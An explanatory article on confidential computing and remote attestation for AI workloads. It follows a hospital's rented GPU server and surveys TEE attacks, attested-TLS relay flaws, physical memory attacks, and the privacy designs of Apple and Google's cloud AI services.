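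On Thursday an administrator at the provider replaces the virtual machine's kernel with one that edits doctors' prompts, and restarts the machine. The GPU reports all pass again because nobody has touched the GPUs. But the firmware measured the new kernel before starting it, so the register in the TDX report has the wrong value, just as the toy register held 93 instead of 86. The administrator cannot correct the value without invalidating Intel's signature, and cannot reuse Monday's report because it contains an old nonce. The broker therefore refuses to release the key, and the altered kernel cannot decrypt the checkpoint.

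The final value alone doesn't show which component changed. The hospital also needs the boot log, which lists the hash of each component in order. It can recompute the final value from the log to confirm that nobody has edited the log, and then look for the entry that differs from its own records.

Many refusals will have causes other than tampering. If the hospital updates its own kernel and forgets to record the new value, the broker will refuse to start the hospital's legitimate job. Intel warns that its service returns no token when NVIDIA's service is down, and that a nonce may expire during a long delay. If the hospital let staff release the key by hand after such failures, an attacker would only need to persuade someone that the failure was routine.

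### Tying the containers and weights to the report

The boot measurements do not automatically cover everything that loads afterwards. For example, the serving program vLLM often comes in a *container*, a package with a program and the libraries it needs, and the model weights come as separate files.

The hospital can cover both the container and the weights by listing their hashes in a settings file that the machine measures at the start. Software that the machine has also measured then hashes them and loads only what is on the list. If an administrator swaps the weights, their hash won't match the list and the software won't load them. If he also changes the list, the final register value changes and the broker withholds the key.

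The settings can contain the hospital's public key instead of a hash. The machine will then accept any container that the hospital has signed, which is convenient for software that changes every week. But it will also accept every old version that the hospital ever signed. Last month's checkpoint would therefore pass a signature check, and it would decrypt if the hospital had reused its encryption key. Checking for the hash of the current checkpoint would rule out the old one, and so would using a new encryption key for every checkpoint, provided the broker stops releasing the old keys.

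In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine downloads signed and encrypted containers and models directly into its protected memory, so the host never handles a readable copy. Someone with the right credentials may still be able to access the virtual machine afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, widely used software for managing containers, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. Attestation normally happens once, at the start, and does not reveal this later access.

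EnclaveX, a system built by four researchers, hashes the AI application itself and releases keys only to that application. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. The researchers found that the extra check added about 0.015 seconds, but they did not report trying to break it. Two of them work for Scontain, whose software EnclaveX uses.

### Integrity, or only secrecy?

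Encrypting memory does not by itself protect its integrity. If someone alters encrypted bytes in the server's memory, the processor may decrypt them to nonsense and keep running, so that a model weight becomes a random number. An attacker might also replace part of the memory with an old encrypted copy, much as a storage administrator could restore last month's checkpoint.

Memory integrity therefore needs its own protection. SEV-SNP tracks which virtual machine owns each page of memory and prevents the hypervisor from overwriting a page or swapping it for another. NVIDIA's GPUs can work with AMD's older SEV technology, but Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP because of attacks on memory integrity. TDX also has memory integrity checks. These protections work against the host's software, but researchers have broken some of them by attaching equipment to the machine.

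Transfers between the main processor and the GPU have both kinds of protection. NVIDIA encrypts them with AES-GCM, which adds to each message a tag computed with the secret key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the receiver computes a different tag and rejects the message. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that encryption without a tag could let errors through undetected. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If someone resends message 500 when the receiver expects message 501, the tag does not match.

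Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs certain commands to a security processor in the H100 GPU but does not encrypt them, so the host can read them but can't change them without detection. The signals this processor sends back are neither signed nor encrypted. The researchers considered this a possible risk because the host could manipulate the signals, and they wanted an explanation from NVIDIA.

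The H100's memory is unencrypted. It is in the same package as the processor, and the firewall keeps the host from reading or changing the weights stored there. This protects the weights' secrecy and integrity against an attacker who controls the host's software, but not against one who opens the package and probes the connections inside. NVIDIA does not promise protection against that attack, which it considers highly impractical.

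### Does it work with more than one GPU?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to regulate AI through hardware, states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support workloads that span several GPUs. If this were right, the hospital could not protect a job that uses all eight GPUs.

NVIDIA's documents contradict this claim. The August 2025 white paper describes an eight-GPU mode for Hopper and another for Blackwell, the generation in the hospital's server. NVIDIA separately announced that the Hopper mode was generally available. The *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's confidential-container software list the Blackwell B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and version 1.1.0 of the notes adds the B300.

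Ansari took the claim from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, which described the products then on sale. Gu and colleagues also found multi-GPU support switched off in the Hopper release they tested. NVIDIA's release 580 supported only one B200 per virtual machine, but in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with the later 590 driver. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it was using such protection in production on B200 systems, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs. This is the company's own claim, but together with NVIDIA's documents it leaves little doubt that Ansari's statement was out of date when it appeared in April.

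In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the GPUs exchange unencrypted data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Someone who could tap the connections inside the server might read or alter that data. Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated hardware. NVIDIA's container design requires one virtual machine to take every GPU on the host, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, so the provider can't rent half of the hospital's server to someone else.

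Ansari's broader objection still applies, because the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs and a protected group of eight covers only a small part of one. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a single security domain.

| Generation | Largest protected unit | Traffic between GPUs | Availability |
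|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one server | Unencrypted | Generally available |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine; whole racks only without one | Encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Corvex reports production use on servers; rack support announced in October 2026 |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors | Encrypted | NVIDIA lists it as supported; CoreWeave has announced plans for smaller Rubin servers |

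Protection for a whole rack is very new, and hardware that is available to buy is not necessarily available to rent with the protection switched on. In October 2026 CoreWeave said it "intends" to offer the Rubin generation's confidential computing, starting with selected bare-metal environments, where the customer gets the machine without a hypervisor. It named one Rubin system, an eight-GPU server due in the last quarter of 2026.

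Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, says support for existing Blackwell racks was announced on 21 October. These racks use a mode called confidential bare metal, in which the customer must build and secure the host operating system and all the software above it. A large AI laboratory may want that much control, but a hospital probably lacks the staff for it.

### What does it cost in speed?

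NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with confidential mode on. The figure comes from its own tests, published in July 2026. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model, at 8-bit precision on HGX B300, an eight-GPU Blackwell platform, with Intel TDX. It compared the same virtual machine with confidential mode on and off, using prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens, and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests.

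Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the loss exceeded the 2% implied by the slogan. It averaged about 5% for the short prompts and 3% for the long ones. Even the largest drop would be equivalent to the hospital losing only about 0.6 of its eight GPUs.

Schambach and colleagues found a much higher overhead under different conditions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, on one H200 with TDX. Prompts and answers were 128 tokens long, and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU handles together) ranged from 1 to 64. As the batch grew, the overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine fell from 73.9% to 35.2% for the time between tokens and from 62.8% to 35.0% for throughput. For single requests, the overhead in the time to the first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as the prompt grew from 32 to 1,024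 tokens.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Confidential mode adds a delay each time the main processor sends the GPU work or data. On the H200, the data passes through a *bounce buffer*, an area of shared memory where the processor or GPU leaves encrypted data for the other to copy and decrypt. A small model with few requests gives the GPU little work per transfer, so the delay makes up more of the total time. NVIDIA used a large model, newer GPUs and serving software modified to reduce this delay. Schambach and colleagues did not test Blackwell or more than one GPU, so their figures neither confirm nor refute NVIDIA's.

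A newer method would let the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection, without the bounce buffer. It needs support from the main processor, the GPU and any switch between them. Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA does not yet support it.

Neither test measured fine-tuning, which the hospital also does on its server. For the letters, the slowdown will depend on the size of the model and how many doctors use it at once. A small model serving one ward at night would be closer to the H200 test, and a large model serving the whole hospital at noon would be closer to NVIDIA's.

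## What can be wrong when the attestation is valid?

The hospital's key broker released the key on Monday because genuine chips had signed the right hashes. The hospital therefore knows which software started, but it doesn't know whether that software had flaws, whether it was still running unmodified an hour later, whether the machine that signed the report is the one receiving the doctors' notes, or whether someone has attached equipment to the server's memory.

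### Code that goes wrong after the check

Suppose the serving program has a bug in how it handles very long requests, and someone sends a request that triggers the bug and makes the program run its instructions in an order its developers never intended. This doesn't change the file on disk or the register that recorded the file's hash at the start. If the hospital then asks for another report, it will get a genuine one with a fresh nonce and all the right hashes.

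Repeating the attestation is still worthwhile because it shows that nobody has restarted the machine with different software. Linux can also hash files as it opens them, which adds programs that load later to the record. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of protected GPUs on Google Cloud, recommends this kind of check for the GPU driver. But the check only covers files, and Tuesday's attack changed only memory.

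*Control-flow attestation* tries to record what a program does while it runs. The verifier first works out which blocks of code may follow which. A monitor then reports the blocks as they execute, and the verifier looks for a step the program should never take. Researchers have done this for ordinary processors for about ten years. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to programs that run partly on a GPU. Five of the six researchers work at NVIDIA.

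A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so keeping a separate record for each would overload it. WarpGuard instead writes one 16-byte record per warp, a group of 32 threads that normally execute the same instruction together. It also records which GPU program the main processor launched, from which point in its own code, and with how many threads. This matters because an attacker might launch a genuine program in the wrong place. In a robot, for example, the attacker could replace the obstacle detector with another approved model that rarely reports an obstacle.

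One test of WarpGuard used a known attack. A GPU program calls a function that adds 1 to a number, but a crafted input makes the program jump from there to a second function, which adds 10. Both functions belong to the genuine program, so its hash doesn't change. WarpGuard detected the jump because the first function should never lead to the second.

The WarpGuard paper tests only this attack. It argues from the design that WarpGuard would also catch swapped GPU programs and altered thread counts, but the prototype only prints a list of launches for a person to inspect. The prototype also collects records from the main processor but doesn't check them.

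WarpGuard is also slow. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, eight image models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only the start of each function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block. Even with the smallest slowdown, the hospital would need almost two servers to do the work of one. In the researchers' simpler tests, most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Built-in tracing hardware can reduce the overhead on CPUs to below 5%, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

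WarpGuard would not protect the hospital from its provider, because it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and the monitor itself. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest combining it with a TEE, but the Jetson has no TEE for its GPU. They also exclude attacks that change only data. A model weight is data, and if someone alters it in memory, the GPU executes the same instructions but multiplies by a different number, so even a perfect record of the control flow would miss the change.

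After the virtual machine starts, the hospital mostly has to rely on ordinary security work. It can install fixes promptly, keep unnecessary software off the machine, and restart regularly from a measured image, which clears anything an attacker has left only in memory.

### A familiar hash of unfamiliar software

A matching hash doesn't show that the software is sound, and only the vendor can check this for much of the software on a GPU server. Gu and colleagues found that the only open-source component of NVIDIA's confidential mode was the GPU kernel module, which is part of the driver. They think this makes it difficult to judge whether the system meets the requirements of confidential computing.

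CENSUS ran into the same problem on Google Cloud in April 2025. It had early access to a machine with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and tried to establish where the reference values came from. It got a different answer for each layer:

- For the operating system, CENSUS took a public Ubuntu image, calculated the hash it expected in one of the registers, and found exactly that hash in the report.
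- It rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX reports from published source code, and the result had the same hash as Intel's signed version.
- The TDX module is the Intel software that isolates the virtual machine from the host. The report includes its hash, but CENSUS found no documented way to rebuild the module and obtain the same one.
- Google provided a signed copy of the virtual machine's startup firmware and a tool for checking its measurement, but not the source code. CENSUS wrote that trust in this firmware comes down to "blind acceptance or significant reverse engineering".

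A customer could therefore verify its entire operating system and still have to trust the code underneath without verifying it. These findings are about an early-access service eighteen months ago, and Intel or Google may have published more since.

CENSUS also found that the GPU signs hashes of the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU, and the GPU's report would still look normal. The hospital has to catch such a driver through the Intel report, so the image that the virtual machine measures must include the driver.

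Intel could forge a report. It can derive the private key that certifies a server's attestation key, so it could sign an altered report without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and the risk matters less to a hospital than to European governments that want clouds beyond the reach of foreign companies. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency is among those questioning whether confidential computing can provide that independence.

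Published source code and repeatable builds let anyone check that a vendor's file came from the source it published, but somebody still has to read that source to find the mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a review. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, runs AI features on users' messages inside TEEs, and the auditors found that an attacker could save one of the system's attestation reports and use it indefinitely. Comparing hashes would not have revealed this, because the faulty software was exactly what Meta meant to run.

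A known flaw can also take time to fix. When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. A customer in that position has to keep running the older version, even if the customer knows it has a flaw, and that version will continue to pass attestation.

### A good report from the wrong machine

The hospital's broker talks to the server over TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the two sides agree on secret keys. The attestation report must be tied to these keys. Otherwise the provider could put a compromised machine in the middle and forward a genuine report from a clean one, an attack that OPAQUE's standard guards against.

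This is a *relay attack*, which *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already described. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker can keep forwarding requests to the genuine service, so that everything appears to work. The wards would get their letters as usual, but the attacker's machine in the middle would read the notes and could change the letters.

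A fresh nonce does not stop an attacker from presenting a genuine machine's report as their own. After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta began putting a random number from the user's TLS connection into every report, which rules out old reports. But an attacker can forward that number to a genuine machine and get back a new report that contains it.

TDX reports have a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. *Attested TLS* uses such a field to link the report to the TLS connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of filling the field during the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for possible attacks. They found that none prevented relay attacks.

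| What the report contains | Where the researchers found it in use |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's system for WhatsApp |
| A separate nonce for attestation | No product named |
| The *early exporter*, a value calculated from the client's opening message | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | No product named |
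| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Contrast, from Edgeless Systems; Cocos AI; trial code from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| The attestation nonce, the server's public key and the early exporter | A draft internet standard for attested TLS |

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains that including the server's public key in the report exposes a machine in the middle that uses its own key, because the two keys don't match. If the machine only forwards the encrypted traffic, it can't read it.

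This protection lasts only as long as the matching private key stays inside the virtual machine. Sardar and colleagues consider what happens if the key leaks, either through a bug or because someone supplied it from outside and kept a copy. The machine in the middle can then complete the handshake itself while the genuine server provides the report. The public-key methods therefore depend on how well the software protects that key. A hospital whose server generates the key internally is safer than one whose provider supplies it at startup.

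The researchers state precisely what a sound method would have to guarantee. Suppose the client accepts a report on a connection with secret x, and the server issued the same report on a connection with secret y. Then for every report and every pair of secrets,

x = y

They define three levels of this guarantee, depending on which secret x and y stand for. At the first level it is the shared secret from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, at the second the key that protects the client's part of the handshake, and at the third the key that protects the data the client sends afterwards. The hospital needs the third level because the key to its weights is sent after the handshake. But the two sides calculate the third-level key from the handshake messages, including the one that carries the report. The report can't contain a value that depends on the report itself, so a method that attests during the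 handshake can reach the second level at most.

Their remedy is to finish the handshake and then attest over the resulting connection. A draft standard for this is under discussion. Gu, Chen and colleagues instead propose TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary key for each connection came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It doesn't require changes to the service's own software.

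The official record of the flaw is narrower than the research. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), covers only Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10.

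Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in web servers, has the same score. The comparison makes the new flaw sound worse than it is, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, while the score for Cocos AI assumes an attacker who already has some access to the machine and can carry out a complex attack. But a cloud provider's administrator has such access, so the access requirement gives the hospital little reassurance.

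Most of the makers accepted the findings. The researchers first reported the problem in October 2025, and Cocos AI published a security advisory the following March. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium's project declared its trial code vulnerable and shut down the repository five days later. The standard's drafters withdrew their draft the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July. Cocos AI published two more in August, both with a severity of 9.1, and Privasys, another confidential-computing company, published five in September.

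The researchers broke a particular way of building attested TLS, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna's blog post *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* makes this point in reply to news reports of a "fundamental flaw" in confidential computing. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and so has an interest in saying this, but the researchers' own remedy also relies on attestation. A customer should ask its provider whether attestation happens during or after the handshake, and where the server's private key comes from.

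### Equipment on the memory bus

Everything so far assumes that attackers cannot extract secrets from the chips. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that break this assumption by placing a device between a server's memory modules and their sockets. The attacker needs physical access to a server of the right type, but very little money.

| Attack | Hardware | What it broke | Reported cost of equipment |
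|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which exposed protected data | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Recorded encrypted memory traffic and recovered an attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Recovered attestation keys from Intel servers and other secret keys from AMD virtual machines | Under $1,000 |

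SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX customers still depend on it because the program that signs TDX reports runs under SGX. TDX servers use DDR5 memory, so TEE.fail is the attack that applies to the hospital's server.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness, the processor's use of deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value until the key changes.

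In a simplified example, suppose a program stores a number at address 12, where the processor always encrypts 4 as 61 and 9 as 30. Someone who records the traffic sees 61, then 30, then 61 again, and can tell that the first and third numbers are equal without knowing what they are. If he can get the program to store numbers he knows, he can work out what other encrypted values stand for. A program that signs documents stores intermediate results that depend on its secret key, and enough matches of this kind can reveal the key.

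An attacker may also be able to restore an old encrypted value in memory. For example, if 4 was stored as 61 and the program has since replaced it with 9, the attacker can put 61 back, and the processor will decrypt it to 4 and continue. Without replay protection, the processor has no record of which value is current.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can do much more damage than one who reads a single machine's memory. In the toy example of measured boot, the hospital's broker expected the register to hold 86. Someone with a stolen key can write 86 into a report without loading the right firmware, kernel and serving program, then add the hospital's nonce and sign it. The report will pass even if the machine behind it has no protection.

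Instead of extracting the key from the hospital's server, an attacker can buy a suitable Intel server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for other machines until Intel revokes the key. TEE.fail reports that an attacker can also use stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's report.

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attacks such as WireTap and TEE.fail. Sardar and colleagues point out that neither attack received a CVE number, the identifier most companies use to track known flaws. A hospital that searched the usual databases for problems with its hardware could easily miss them.

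According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's design, by contrast, assumes that an attacker may have physical access and excludes only more advanced attacks, such as opening the GPU's package. A device in a memory socket can reach the main processor's memory, though not the GPU's.

A real fix would require a new memory-encryption engine inside the processor. The engine in Intel's version of SGX for personal computers resisted attacks of this class because it varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

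### Which building is the chip in?

If the processor can't protect itself from someone who opens the server, the next best thing is to know that the server is somewhere strangers can't open it. An ordinary attestation report doesn't include the server's location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek et al., 2025) proposes a way to add it by tying a confidential virtual machine to a known provider's data centre.

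Their method uses a TPM, a component that stores keys and signs statements about a computer. It may be a separate chip or software run by the host. The virtual machine's attestation report authenticates a key in the host's TPM, and the cloud provider signs a certificate for that TPM. A customer who checks both can conclude that the virtual machine runs on one of the provider's computers. According to Sakurai, a physical TPM takes about 0.55 seconds to produce a signed statement and a virtual one takes about 0.3 seconds, a delay that hardly matters for a check at startup. He objects more to relying on another component, since researchers have broken some TPMs without physical access.

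Sakurai, who works for the Japanese confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes an alternative that does not use the TPM. Every processor has a unique number, which the customer can read from the attestation evidence, and the provider signs a certificate for each processor it owns. Suppose someone extracts the key from his own processor, number 9032. He can forge reports, but Intel's certificate for that key still identifies processor 9032. The hospital sees that its provider has not certified 9032 and refuses to release its key. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on a TDX machine.

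Chip makers have similar schemes. AMD can give a cloud provider its own attestation keys, so a report shows which provider's machine it came from. Intel has proposed certificates of ownership for servers with SGX or TDX, explicitly to counter physical attacks, and already ships the software for them.

In all of these schemes, the provider or owner vouches for its own machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, wants several parties to vouch for machines together. Its members keep a public register of processors and their locations. Adding a machine requires evidence, such as a visit by witnesses, and then a majority vote. This makes it harder for a single company to lie about where a machine is, but Sakurai considers the procedure costly.

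Knowing the location helps most when the suspect is somebody other than the data centre's operator. A reseller might claim to run a model at a large cloud company but use a server in its own office and sign the reports with a stolen key. Proof of Cloud would expose this. But the hospital rents directly from the provider and wants protection from the provider's technicians, who can open its server. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. The hospital bought attestation partly to avoid having to trust the operator, but it still has to trust the operator, including its cameras, seals and access rules, to prevent physical attacks.

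Sakurai also argues that proof of location would stop relay attacks on attested TLS. He assumes that a private key can leave the protected machine only through a physical attack, because he treats bugs in the customer's software as a separate problem. But Sardar and colleagues say their attacks work without physical access, and a software bug can leak the key even when the machine is in a secure building. Proof of location therefore cannot replace attestation after the handshake.

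An attacker might also extract a processor's key before the server reaches the data centre, perhaps in a warehouse, and use it to forge reports once the provider has certified the processor. The forged reports would carry the right identification number. Sakurai suggests that when the operator installs a machine, it reset the information that an attacker could use for forgery, and lists resettable identifiers as future work. When the provider sells an old server, it also has to revoke the certificate, or the buyer's machine will still count as part of the cloud.

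## What do the large providers let outsiders check?

The hospital has an IT department that can record hashes and run a key broker. Someone who asks a phone to summarise a message has no such department, so the phone must do the checking, and it can check only what the provider makes available. Several large providers now run AI services in which they promise to hide users' data even from their own staff. The designs differ a good deal in how much of that promise an outsider can test.

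### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The server needs the unencrypted request to run the model, so Apple can't use end-to-end encryption to keep itself from reading it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a server that can process the request without letting the people who run the server read it.

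The user's device first checks the certificates and attestations of several servers, which Apple calls nodes. It then encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the settings so that only those nodes can decrypt them. The load balancers that pass the request along do not have the decryption keys.

Each node in the original design has an Apple chip with a Secure Enclave, the security processor that also protects keys in an iPhone. The Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted code, which Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add to the list while the node runs. Apple protects the integrity of the model files the same way as the code, so an administrator should not be able to swap in another model.

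The nodes are *stateless*, which means they delete the user's data after answering and keep nothing from one request to the next. The Secure Enclave also picks a new random key for the data disk at every restart and does not save the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Apple's engineers have no privileged access to a node, even during an outage. Apple left out remote command lines, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, and a node can send out only the records and metrics that Apple specified beforehand. Apple has no equivalent of the Kubernetes administrator who can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine.

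Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple counts physical attacks among the threats it defends against. It takes high-resolution images of a node's components at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also makes it hard for an attacker to use a compromised node against a chosen user. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each request is encrypted for only a few nodes. If a fleet had 1,000 nodes and each request were encrypted for five of them, one compromised node could decrypt about one request in 200.

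Without the last part of the design, outsiders would have to take Apple's word for all of this. Apple records the measurements of all PCC code in a *transparency log*, a public, append-only record of software releases. Devices refuse to send data to a node unless its attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software update comes out, if that is sooner.

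Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so outsiders mostly get compiled programs. A build can be in use for up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple can examine it. If Apple shipped a malicious build, researchers might discover it late, but Apple could not remove the build's log entry without being detected.

Researchers can run the published software in a simulated node on a Mac. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, used these tools to find a flaw that compromised PCC's guarantees, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Apple paid him $150,000 (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026). The flaw was in Apple's own released software, so somebody had to read the code to find it, and comparing measurements with the log would not have revealed it.

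Apple also commissions outside audits of how it sets up, rechecks and protects its nodes. The auditor reports every quarter on the preceding twelve months, and the latest report Apple lists covers the period ending 30 April 2026. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services, so these reports are evidence about Apple's procedures but not about the answers users receive.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

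At first Apple designed the chip, server and operating system for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), as well as the phone that checked them. On 8 June 2026 it announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. The new nodes combine NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chip. Nodes with Apple chips remain in use.

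Some of PCC therefore now runs on the same kinds of technology as the hospital's server, including the Intel technology that TEE.fail broke. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two relevant defences. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which should expose a report signed with a key from an Intel server outside the fleet. Software attestation must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who had stolen an Intel key would then still need to defeat the other vendor's chip.

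Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's firmware and operating system, although a confidential virtual machine is supposed to be safe from its host. Few cloud customers can read the software underneath their virtual machine, but according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host system so that outsiders could inspect it.

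At launch, the service did not yet have all the protections in the published design. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set over a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year. Apple keeps control of the PCC software on Google's machines, and Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

### Why attestation needs a public log

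Suppose a provider, perhaps under pressure from a government, builds a version of its server software that copies one journalist's prompts. It runs this version on a genuine machine, where nobody else sees it, and sends her phone the new hash as an acceptable value. The attestation report is accurate, the signature is valid and the hash matches the reference value.

A transparency log prevents this because every phone accepts only publicly logged builds. The provider can still log the special build, but researchers can then see it and ask what it is for.

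Such logs commonly arrange their entries in a *hash tree*, so a phone can confirm an entry without downloading the whole log. For example, a log might hold four builds with the two-digit hashes 41, 17, 58 and 23. The toy rule from measured boot can combine them in pairs by multiplying the left number by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

- The first pair gives 7 × 41 + 17 = 304, or 04.
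- The second pair gives 7 × 58 + 23 = 429, or 29.
- Together they give 7 × 4 + 29 = 57, which is the *root* of the tree.

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. When a server reports the build with hash 58, the phone needs only two more hashes, the neighbour's 23 and the first pair's 04. It calculates 29 from 58 and 23, then 57 from 04 and 29, and accepts the build because 57 is the published root.

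If the special build has hash 60, the same steps give 43 and then 71, and the phone sends nothing. A real log uses a cryptographic hash because a cheat could find numbers that fit the toy rule, as with measured boot. The check stays short as the log grows, taking only 20 hashes for a log with a million builds.

The tree also shows whether anyone has changed earlier entries. An observer who saved the root when the log held only the first two builds would have 04. The operator can now supply 29, and the observer can confirm that 04 and 29 together produce 57. If the operator had replaced the first build in the meantime, this check would fail with a real hash function.

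The operator could still cheat by keeping two logs and signing a root of 57 for the public and 71 for the journalist. Her phone would find the special build in its own version of the log and accept it. To catch this, independent parties have to collect the roots that different users receive and compare them. Without that monitoring, a log run by one company provides little more assurance than that company's list of approved hashes.

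### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists summarizing recordings on Pixel phones as an early use. The servers that receive and direct requests run in AMD-based TEEs, and the models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

In the first version of Private AI Compute, the phone relied on Google to check the server's attestation. The phone encrypted its data with a public key that came with its software. A Google system called Keystore held the private key and used it only for a server with a valid token, which another system, Borg Prime, issued after checking the server's attestation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that these checks used "internal reference values". Google published hashes of its server programs but put off outside inspection of the attestation evidence to later releases. A researcher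 who has only a program's hash can tell when the program has changed, but not what it does.

Google hired NCC Group, the firm that had reviewed AWS's Nitro platform. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days. The review covered the overall architecture and selected components, but excluded the AMD-based computing platform and the phone apps. The consultants found several problems, including a timing leak that might, under particular conditions, reveal which user had sent a request. They considered the leak hard to exploit.

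Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a whole. Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that sends a copy of the data elsewhere. They call this power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that runs the model could build in a way to extract data. Their argument is sound for the chip, but it does not follow that Google must also be the only judge of which software is acceptable. In Apple's design, the phone takes part in that decision.

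Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reported in September that Google had published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

The same update, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduced a persistent memory that would follow users from one device to another, so the service would no longer be stateless. Google says only users' devices will hold the keys, which protects the memory's secrecy. Like the hospital's checkpoints, the memory will need separate protection against someone restoring an earlier copy.

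### Confidential Space and the independent verifier

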